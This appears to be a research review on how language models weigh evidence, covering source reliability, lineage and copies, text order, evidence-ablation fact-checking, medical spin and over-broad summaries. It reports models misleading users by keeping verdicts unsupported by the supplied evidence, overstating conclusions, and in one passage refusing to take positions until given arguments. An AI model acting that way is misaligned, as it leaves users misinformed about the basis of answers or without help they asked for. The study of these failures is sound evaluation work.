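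The recognition scores cover only cases in which one source was better. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, GPT-5.4 recognised in 4.3% of cases that they were equal, and Qwen3.8-27B in 0.3%, whereas Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol did so at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B recovered the exact counts for both sources in only 36.2% of cases. Some models can therefore rank two sources by their histories without working out how reliable either one is, which a reader needs to know to weigh a report.

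### How large the effect should be

When a 7/8 source contradicts a 4/8 source, the odds calculation in the first section gives odds of 7 to 1 for the better source's claim. A reader who starts from even odds and always picks the more probable claim would switch after every swap and score 100 points. A reader who picks each claim in proportion to its probability would side with the better source 87.5% of the time and score 75 points.

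GPT-6 Sol meets the stricter version of this standard, but a low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the two cabinets aren't equally likely at the start. The trusted record places the binder in one of them at 10:00, and binders often stay where they are. The incomplete tag also weakens both reports. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the evidence concerns a different binder, and that such evidence would be equally likely to point to either cabinet, the better observer's report multiplies the odds by only 2.2 (0.6875 divided by 0.3125). A reader who also put the odds at 3 to 1 that the binder had not moved would choose its 10:00 location whichever observer had the better history, and would score zero.

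Zhang and colleagues do not define a correct answer when no trusted record resolves a conflict. The swap effect measures how much a model relies on source history, and a higher score is better only under further assumptions about the scenario.

### Evidence lineage

To test whether models give extra weight to new records but not to copies, the researchers added reports in steps. First, one messenger passed on one record, and then the same messenger repeated it. Next, the researchers added a second messenger with the same record, and finally they gave the second messenger a separate record. The figures show how many percentage points each step added to the share of answers that favoured the reported claim.

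| Model | Same messenger repeats the record | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern, although it made little use of source history. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two steps that added no evidence had a combined effect of 27.0 points, as much as the separate record. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a claim when a messenger repeated it. This is also an error, because repetition isn't evidence against a claim.

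Repetition mattered less here than in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, where a duplicated table could outweigh a government source. One likely reason is that these prompts state which record each message passes on. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most models discount exact repetitions heavily.

In another part of the study, GPT-6 Sol's lineage effect was only 0.7 points. This part crossed three factors: whether both sources had been right in 7 or 4 of their 8 earlier cases, whether the identifying information was complete, and whether the reports came from one record or two (lineage). Source history alone moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points. The model accepted nearly every claim from good sources and almost none from poor ones, so lineage could have shifted the average by at most 5.7 points. The same model can therefore show almost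 no lineage effect in one test and a large one in another. Claude Opus 4.7's effect also varied, at 55.0 points in this part and 27.0 in the other, so neither figure is a fixed weight that the model gives to independent evidence.

### Event time and text order

The order of paragraphs in a prompt doesn't show when the events they describe happened, so a report about 08:00 is out of date even if it comes after the trusted 10:00 record. The researchers therefore varied time and position separately. The reports described either 08:00 or 12:00, and appeared either before or after that record.

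GPT-6 Sol handled this almost perfectly. Its acceptance of the reports' claim rose by 99.8 points when the reports described 12:00 instead of 08:00, and changed by 0.2 points when they were moved in the text. Event time shifted Qwen3.5-27B's acceptance by 52.3 points, but the model also favoured whatever came last in the text, by 43.7 points. InternVL3.5-14B favoured whatever came first, by 39.4 points, and event time shifted its acceptance by only 17.0 points.

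GPT-5.4's order effect averaged 13.8 points in favour of the later text, but it was 1.7 points for reports about 08:00 and 26.0 points for reports about 12:00.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether inserting extra text just before the final question could make a model rely on facts already in the prompt. They used three Qwen models and all 500 scenarios. The table gives the history-swap effect in points for each version.

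| Inserted text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant padding, about as long as the ledger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a ledger, arranged by source and evidence | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both 27B models rely more on source history. Since the restatement added no evidence, an ideal reader's answers would have stayed the same. The change is stronger evidence of a fault than the low scores, because no assumption about where the binder started out can justify it.

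Much of the benefit may come from the model not having to count. In an earlier test on 300 scenarios, appending the two exact counts raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points and Qwen3.6-27B's from 4.7 to 23.0. Qwen3.8-27B's swap effect stayed at zero even with the counts, and the later interventions did not include that model.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also confirms that the form of evidence affects how much weight models give it. The study showed nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a sequence or as totals, then added new tosses to see how firmly the models held their estimates. An ideal reader would give the original results the weight of 64 new tosses in either form. The models gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses as a sequence and between 9 and 151 as totals, so a summary can lead models to give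 evidence too much weight as well as too little. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67 for both forms.

Arranging the facts in a ledger didn't clearly change the swap effect compared with just restating them. Adding the rule increased the effect the most. Under the rule, the models had to consider source history, the quality and independence of the evidence, and event time, and not treat copies as independent corroboration. The rule didn't specify how much each factor should count or which answer to choose. Since the rule explicitly mentions source history, the increase shows that the 27B models can follow such an instruction, but not that they have become better at judging evidence in general. The researchers never tested the rule without the ledger, so the rule alone might have worked just as well.

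The changes also affected how the models used other cues. Restating the facts reduced the effect of a separate record by 14 to 21 points in all three models. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the rule to the ledger more than restored that effect but lowered the response to event time from 82.3 to 70.5 points. Qwen3.5-9B continued to ignore source history, but the rule raised its response to a separate record from 36.2 to 58.2 points. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter.

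These interventions changed only the prompt, and only for models from one family. They don't show whether training would have a more lasting effect, or whether Claude or Grok would respond the same way.

### What padding does to order effects

Irrelevant padding had little effect on the models' use of source history but a large effect on their sensitivity to text order. In this table, negative figures mean the model favoured the later text, and positive figures mean it favoured the earlier text.

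| Model | No added text | Padding | Restated facts | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 34.9 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −41.8 | −16.0 | −6.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −26.7 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

In the original prompt, the last block of evidence comes right before the question. Padding separates the two, which may weaken the advantage of being the most recent text. This would explain why padding moved all three models towards the earlier text, by 15 to 26 points, though the researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The 27B models had favoured the later text, so the shift brought them closer to zero, but it took Qwen3.5-9B further away.

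Without the padding condition, the ledger would have looked much more effective than it was. It reduced Qwen3.5-27B's order effect by 39.7 points compared with the original prompt, but padding alone reduced it by 25.8 points, about two-thirds as much. Many prompt trials compare a new instruction only with no instruction, so they can't show whether an improvement comes from the meaning of the added words or from their length and position. The instruction might also seem to help one model and harm another when the same shift in position caused both effects.

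### Lineage in published clinical trials

All 500 scenarios are scripted, including the 80 in a more natural style. Real documents seldom present their sources so clearly. Medical literature is a more realistic test because a single clinical trial often produces several papers.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested models on the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The models first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 identified ARISE as the independent study in 10 out of 10 requests. But when asked separately to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in 5 out of 5 cases. The same happened with papers on asthma and kidney disease.

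These questions have correct answers, so the mismatch is an error. GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats of a report, but had difficulty when a new paper presented new analyses of patients whose results the model had already counted.

The researchers then supplied trial identifiers and told the models to group papers by trial. On two further medical topics, this cut GPT-5.5's error from 4 out of 5 cases to none, and the model continued to credit independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time. These comparisons covered only five topics and included repeated runs of the same prompts, so they don't show how common the error is across medicine.

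Models differ similarly in how they handle news reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models accepted far more false claims about invented people when three reports repeated them instead of one. A note that all the reports were reprints of the same wire story made no difference to these models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took that information into account, whether it came as a note or a table.

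### Tests with an exact answer

Researchers can only judge whether a model gives a source the right weight if they know what the right weight is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a case where it is known, using two sources that each issue three reports about a hidden state. Each report has a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors in a single source's reports from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and gave the model all these figures in the prompt.

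The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The middle columns give the weights of the second and third reports relative to one independent report. The last column gives the factor by which all three reports multiply the odds, calculated from those weights.

| Correlation between reports | Second report | Third report | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.4 |
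| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

A second report from the same source can therefore add anything from no evidence to as much as an independent report would. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities without special instructions. When told to count each source only once, both followed the instruction exactly, so they discarded real evidence when the reports were independent, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent.

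This is closer to a probability exercise than to reading a document, because a real report never states the correlation between its sources' errors. But it suggests another explanation for the gaps Zhang and colleagues found. The two models that came close to the correct probabilities reasoned before answering, while Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which did much worse, ran with reasoning switched off. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the Qwen models also answered without reasoning, while the commercial models ran on their providers' own settings. Part of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may therefore come from how the researchers ran them.

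Models can also rely too much on a source even when the prompt states how accurate it is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models questions with four options, along with a predictor's choice and its accuracy. The choice carries no information if the predictor is right 25% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other options, and it can be ruled out if the predictor is never right. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in each case.

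## Experiments that change or remove the support for a claim

The experiments described so far changed who made a claim, or how often that source had been right. Others keep the source the same and change the support. In the filter report, a tester could keep the sentence "the filter removes 90% of the lead" but delete the table or replace it with a customer's testimonial. A reader who relies on the evidence should trust the claim less in both cases.

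### Rewriting web pages that disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions that websites answer differently, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they searched Google for both answers and took the most relevant passage from each page. Two of the tested models, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, labelled each passage as arguing for yes or for no, and the researchers kept only the passages on which the two labels agreed. Each tested model then received one passage from each side and was told to answer the question yes or no using only the information in the text.

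win rate = share of pairings in which the model gives the answer that the passage argues for

The experiment paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. For example, pairing a passage against aspartame with five passages in favour of aspartame made ten trials. If the model sided with the passage against aspartame in seven of them, that passage's win rate was 70%.

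The researchers then had a language model edit the passages that argued for "yes". Some edits added signs of credibility that matter to human readers, such as scientific references or a more neutral tone. Others made the passage look more relevant, for example by opening it with "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, adding signs of credibility either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, while making the passage look more relevant raised it substantially.

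The finding about relevance is more worrying, because repeating the question adds no evidence. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, because they were worth little as evidence: a language model had inserted them, and the models under test could not look them up.

Wan and colleagues also prompted the models to rate single passages from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were. The ratings correlated only weakly with the win rates. Schuster and colleagues later found a similar gap between models' stated source preferences and the sources they follow.

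### Restating a claim and adding detail

A document can also contain more text without containing more support for its claims. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave six models answers that contradicted those the models had given from memory. For example, when a model answered that the fourth season of the television show *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, the prompt gave the number as 15. The model could then choose its original answer, the one in the prompt or "Uncertain".

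The researchers first measured how firmly each model held its own answer. They asked every question in seven different wordings and grouped the replies that agreed:

memory strength = sum over groups of (share of replies in the group × logarithm of that share)

Memory strength is 0, the maximum, when all seven replies match, and about −0.68 when four replies are of one kind and three of another. Every model kept its own answer more often as memory strength increased.

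They then varied the text that backed the new answer. "Direct evidence" was one sentence stating that answer. "Indirect evidence" added details, such as the title and date of the season's first episode. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the new answer on commonly asked questions. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set, on which acceptance rates with one-sentence evidence were up to 4 points higher.

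| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | One sentence and two paraphrases | Three sentences with added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 81% | 87% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 73% | 87% | 84% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 60% | 76% | 83% | 81% |

Paraphrases were the most effective at getting all four models to accept a claim, though repeating a claim in other words should add nothing. The direct "evidence" also only restated the claim. The researchers count acceptance as a success because they want models to follow the documents they are given, but the result looks much worse as a measure of how well models weigh evidence. Claude 3.5 perhaps reacted most sensibly to a single contradictory sentence, choosing "Uncertain" 42% of the time and its own answer only 2% of the time.

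An assertive tone can also affect a model's answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a sentence shifted a model's answer probabilities, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Schuster and colleagues used in training. In the Pythia models, an older open-weight family, statements beginning with "Definitely" shifted the answers to yes-or-no questions more than plain statements did. In the one model they examined in detail, answers about well-known people and places shifted less than answers about obscure ones.

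### Arguments on contested issues

Triedman and Shmatikov (*MILLSTONE*, 2025) object that questions like those of Wan and colleagues can themselves bias a model towards one answer. This bias matters less when comparing edited passages, since the question stayed the same before and after each edit, but it could distort a model's overall stance. Triedman and Shmatikov used 107 debates from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about 500 human-written arguments on each side, and reworded every question neutrally. For example, they changed "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" to a choice between the positions that such a diet is beneficial and that it is not.

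Five models answered questions on all the debates, and another four answered questions on the ten debates that divided the first five most. Each model answered with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three times as many arguments for one side as for the other, and with equal numbers for both sides. All nine generally moved towards the side with more arguments. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues when it read no arguments. It favoured removal every time when it read only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against.

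A single dissenting argument sometimes had a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when it saw only arguments against the law. When it also saw one argument in favour, the share of negative verdicts fell to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the answers on at least one issue by more than 50%. So the models were not simply counting arguments, but the experiment can't show whether they responded to the quality of the dissenting argument or to something superficial about it.

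Models tended to respond to the same arguments. The correlation between two models' responses was typically 0.72 within a family and 0.51 across families, although Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses barely correlated with the others. These figures probably overstate how much models agree on what makes an argument good. Triedman and Shmatikov calculated them from the share of "pro" answers when an argument was present, so two models that favored the same sides of the issues would correlate even if the arguments had no effect on either.

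When the prompt contained no arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of its answers. On such topics, its refusals disappeared once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones, which gave it no more reason to favour either side.

These are matters of opinion, and a reader can reasonably change position after hearing a good argument. The results show that models respond to arguments in their context, which matters to anyone who can place text there, but they don't show that the models respond badly.

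### Newer tests of rewritten support

Nobody appears to have repeated Wan and colleagues' edits on 2026 models. The closest successor, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), gave models groups of documents and varied their number, order and redundancy. Repetition, paraphrase and order all influenced the answers. Explicit counter-evidence reduced these effects but did not remove them, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. According to a summary of this study in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh separate arguments for the other side.

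*The Facade of Truth* (2026) keeps a piece of misinformation fixed and improves the invented evidence for it over five rounds. Models rate their belief in the claim from 1 to 5, and the study concludes that they are susceptible to such deception. The average piece of evidence grew from 22.7 to 52.3 words. The share that named a source rose from 0.8% to 28.2%, and the share that gave a time rose from 3.8% to 45.8%. Because these features increased together, we can't tell from the rounds which of them persuades a model. A reader who can't check an account has some reason to prefer one with dates and sources to a vague one, and invented details and fabricated statistics exploit this preference.

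### Deleting the evidence a model cites

Deleting the evidence avoids much of this ambiguity, because it is usually clear what a reader may conclude without it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies deletion to automatic fact-checking. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It must say whether the sentences support the claim, refute it, or do not contain enough information to decide, and it must cite the sentences it relied on.

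In their test, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, the researchers delete the sentences the model cited and ask the model for its verdict again. They then delete whatever it cites next, and continue for four rounds. If only one sentence in the document establishes the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", the correct verdict after that sentence is deleted is "not enough information". In such cases, Llama-3.1-8B often kept its original verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none.

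The filter report shows what a reader should do at each stage to check the claim that the filter removes 90% of the lead.

| Deleted so far | What remains in favour of the claim | What an evidence-bound reader should say |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The table of 40 units | The company's own test supports the figure |
| The table | A description of the test and a reference to a university | Not enough information: the company says it ran a test but gives no results |
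| The table and the university sentence | The description of the test | The same |

The university sentence can't replace the table in the second row, because its information comes from the company. The report doesn't refute the claim now either, because deleting a measurement does not show that the filter works badly. The verdict on "the safest filter on sale" should stay the same throughout, since the report never contained any evidence for that claim.

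### How often the verdicts survived

Deng and colleagues used four collections of claims. FEVER contains claims about facts in Wikipedia, and SciFact has scientific claims with research abstracts. Climate-FEVER covers climate change and Check-COVID the pandemic. The researchers left out claims that lacked evidence from the start, so every claim in the test began with a correct verdict of "support" or "refute". They then calculated:

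retention = accuracy after deletion ÷ accuracy before deletion

Accuracy here means agreement with the original verdict, so a lower figure is better after deletion. The paper reports one minus retention, which the table converts back to retention. Each cell gives retention after one deletion, then after four.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56%, 32% | 52%, 7% | 63%, 27% | 55%, 7% |
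| GPT-4o-mini | 45%, 22% | 37%, 1% | 25%, 3% | 34%, 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33%, 5% | 26%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 31%, 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25%, 2% | 24%, 2% | 26%, 3% | 29%, 4% |

Llama's accuracy on FEVER was 83% before any deletion, and after the first deletion it still gave the original verdict on about 47% of the claims. Where accuracy fell, the models had nearly always switched to "not enough information". Switches between "support" and "refute" averaged less than 3% for every model.

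The researchers conclude that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence they receive, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Only Llama kept more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion, and most models kept almost none after four. All four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The models may have been right to keep some of their verdicts in the early rounds. They had found only 65–70% of the annotated evidence on FEVER, so the first deletion often left good evidence that a careful reader could have used to reach the same verdict. Later rounds remove more of this evidence, which makes retention after four rounds a better guide to parametric knowledge than retention after one. It is still not a clean measure, because if a model keeps its verdict without citing any sentence, there is nothing to delete before the next round.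 After four rounds, retention was highest for Llama and GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, whose Wikipedia facts were likely in the models' training data.

The researchers also looked for signs inside Llama that it was using parametric knowledge. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, and compared the change caused by deleting sentences with the change caused by removing the whole document and asking for general knowledge. The two changes became more alike as more sentences were deleted. On SciFact, their similarity rose from 0.427 to 0.456, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. This is weak evidence that the model was falling back on memory, because a prompt with fewer sentences from the document is bound to be more like a prompt with no document at all.

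### Training on documents with the evidence removed

Models usually learn fact-checking from documents that contain the evidence they need, so training never penalizes them for keeping a verdict after the evidence is removed. Deng and colleagues propose a training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), that adds examples with the evidence removed, in three steps.

1. Three language models independently mark the sentences in a document that bear on the claim. The researchers add the sentences that a majority marks to the existing annotations, which often list only some of the evidence.
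2. Each claim becomes two training examples. One has the full document, with the correct verdict and evidence as the target. The other has the same document without the evidence, and its target is "not enough information" with no citation.
3. Training makes both targets more probable by minimising this loss:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | full document) − log P("not enough information", no citation | document without the evidence)

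A model does badly on the first term if it always abstains and on the second if it never does. The first step matters because the second term would penalize the model for using any supporting sentence left in the shortened document.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on all four collections. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with a version given ordinary training on the full documents. Each cell gives accuracy before deletion, then retention after the first deletion.

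| Collection | Original model | Ordinary training | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1%, 56.2% | 96.2%, 89.3% | 95.7%, 0.9% |
| SciFact | 82.7%, 52.3% | 90.0%, 90.2% | 89.4%, 7.8% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4%, 62.9% | 84.5%, 96.1% | 74.9%, 4.4% |
| Check-COVID | 83.1%, 55.3% | 87.9%, 90.8% | 88.9%, 7.4% |

REAL almost eliminated the surviving verdicts, including on the three collections it had not trained on. Accuracy with the full evidence rose above the original model's on all four collections, so REAL did not work by making the model doubt everything. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, improved in much the same way.

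Deng and colleagues say that the gain does not reduce ordinary accuracy, which is true relative to the original model. In a stricter comparison, with a version that had the same improved annotations but no examples with deleted evidence, REAL lost 0.4 points of accuracy on FEVER, 1.7 on SciFact, 2.2 on Check-COVID and 9.9 on Climate-FEVER. The loss on Climate-FEVER may be so large because that collection consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and a model that has learned to abstain when something seems to be missing could easily abstain too often there.

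Ordinary training made retention much worse, raising it from 56.2% to 89.3% on FEVER. Every example in ordinary training had "support" or "refute" as its target, so the model had little reason to answer "not enough information". This is a simpler explanation for the increase than parametric knowledge, but retention alone can't show whether a model keeps its verdict because it remembers the fact or because it has learned to abstain less.

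The tests also used the same kind of deletion as the training. They don't show how the model would treat a document that had never contained the evidence for a claim, because the researchers excluded such cases.

### When a surviving verdict is a mistake

If a user asks a model whether a claim is true, the model may reasonably draw on everything it knows, so its verdict may be sound even if it stays the same after the evidence is deleted. Similarly, a person who reads that water boils at 100 °C at sea level doesn't stop believing it when someone tears out the page. Keeping the verdict is a mistake only if the task was to judge the claim from the supplied evidence. Deng and colleagues' instruction was to verify each claim "strictly against the provided evidence", so a verdict that the evidence didn't support broke the rules of their test, even when it was true.

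*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives an idea of how often such verdicts are right. The experiment withheld the annotated evidence for 300 claims and supplied only material written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts (63%) matched the reference label. A model with 27 billion parameters reached a verdict on 21 claims, and 17 of those (81%) matched. A user who assumed the verdicts came from the supplied documents would have been misled about the basis for all of them, and would also have received 16 wrong verdicts from the smaller model.

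Joren and colleagues, as summarised in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), found that large models tended to answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

A useful control is to ask about each claim without a document. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) includes this condition for 920 yes-or-no health questions, to measure what models answer from parametric knowledge alone. If a fact-checking model reaches the same verdict without a document as it does after the supporting evidence is deleted, memory is a plausible explanation. If it has no answer without a document but keeps its verdict after the deletion, it is more likely using evidence that the deletion missed or misreading an irrelevant sentence.

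Deleting text also can't show whether it was good evidence. FEVER counts a Wikipedia sentence that states a fact as evidence for that fact. By that standard, a model would pass the test if it cited "Ours is the safest filter on sale" as evidence that the filter is the safest, then answered "not enough information" after the sentence was deleted.

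## Tests of whether models flag unsupported claims

Deng and colleagues told models to check a claim against a document, but people who give a model a document usually want something else. Someone with the filter report might ask "Should I buy this filter?" or "Explain this report to my tenants". In both cases, the model has to point out unprompted that the claim "the safest filter on sale" has no evidence behind it. A model that spots an unsupported claim when asked to check it may still not mention the problem during other tasks.

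### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how 22 models performed with and without being asked to look for spin. The study started with 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Each abstract presented the treatment favourably, although the trial had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. An earlier team of medical researchers had written a version of each abstract without the spin, and had replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B".

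One of the trials compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result was compatible with a benefit, a small harm or no effect. The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other treatment, while the rewritten abstract concludes that it was "not more effective".

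Yun and colleagues first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o Mini 85% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. Because exactly half the abstracts contained spin, these figures can be converted into discrimination, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

discrimination = 2 × accuracy − 1

Discrimination was 34 percentage points for the average model and 94 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was close to zero for a few models, which gave the same answer for nearly every abstract.

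In separate requests that did not mention spin, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. Their ratings were 3.38 points higher on average when they read the spun version. Cancer specialists in the earlier study answered the same question about the same abstracts, and spin raised their ratings by 0.71 points. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the specialists, including those that had detected it with more than 80% accuracy.

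The researchers then tried several ways of drawing the models' attention to spin.

| Prompt | Extra benefit credited to the spun version (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Rate it, given the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 |
| Decide whether there is spin, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

These ratings measure how much a model discounts spin, but not whether it would warn a reader about it. The paired versions provide a control, because a model that distrusted every abstract equally would rate both versions the same. A careful reader might still rate them slightly differently, since some of the spun versions leave out results that the rewritten ones include. For example, a spun abstract about a screening test for cervical disease highlights a favourable result in one subgroup, while the rewritten version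 gives the non-significant overall result. However, the specialists had the same incomplete information, and it affected them much less.

A model could also shrink the difference by lowering both ratings. In the only example the paper gives in full, asking GPT-4o Mini to look for spin before rating the abstracts lowered the spun abstract's rating more, from 7 to 4, than the rewritten one's, which fell from 3 to 2.

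The results were weaker on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions of these abstracts without spin. Average detection accuracy was 60%, or 20 points of discrimination. Giving the models their own verdicts on spin no longer helped (the difference went from 1.99 to 2.00 points), but giving them the correct verdicts reduced the difference to 1.05. One would expect this if the models' own verdicts were often wrong.

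### Hedges and limits that summaries drop

Yun and colleagues also asked the 22 models to summarise the cancer abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments using only these summaries. Treatments whose summaries came from spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rating model. So the summaries passed on the spin, but the three rating models are themselves susceptible to spin, and the researchers did not test the summaries on human readers.

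A summary can also introduce a problem that the original did not have. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for conclusions that were broader than those in the original text, and counted a conclusion as broad if it met at least one of these conditions:

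- It applied to a whole category of people or things, without a number or a word such as "many".
- It reported a past result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the duration, which showed the limits of the evidence.

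Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had only restricted conclusions and 20 had a broad one. The table uses the paper's counts to show how often each model broadened a restricted conclusion or narrowed a broad one. In the middle column, the prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broadened, plain request | Broadened, told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrowed, plain request |
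|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | Not tested | 10% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | Not tested | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 84% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 76% | 15% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 91% | 10% |

The last column shows whether a model is merely careless in rewording conclusions, since carelessness should produce errors in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors were roughly balanced, whereas LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened nearly everything. That column covers only 20 broad conclusions, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

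Most of the models did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling someone not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The instruction also did not mention keeping the doses, the sample or the past tense.

The researchers compared summaries that several GPT models and DeepSeek wrote of 100 clinical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

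This study measures whether a summary preserves the limits in a text, and does not count warnings. Its strict coding treats changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, just like dropping the dose, though the change of tense is much less likely to mislead a doctor. The researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true.

### The SMeL Test

In medical abstracts, the clue to a weak claim lies in the numbers. On the open web it often lies in the source. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test), examined whether models ignore sources that no sensible researcher would use. They divided sources into three classes:

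- Trustworthy sources have editors who review factual claims. The test uses Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia.
- Potentially trustworthy sources, such as Reddit and other forums, mix facts with jokes, anecdotes and misinformation.
- Objectively untrustworthy sources are fictional or have no known author. The test uses fan fiction and rambling, conspiratorial texts from an "unknown" source. In practice it also treats 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire, as untrustworthy.

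GPT-4o wrote the documents, which described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated the style of its source and carried a matching web address. In one pair, a Britannica-style article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in fan fiction remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

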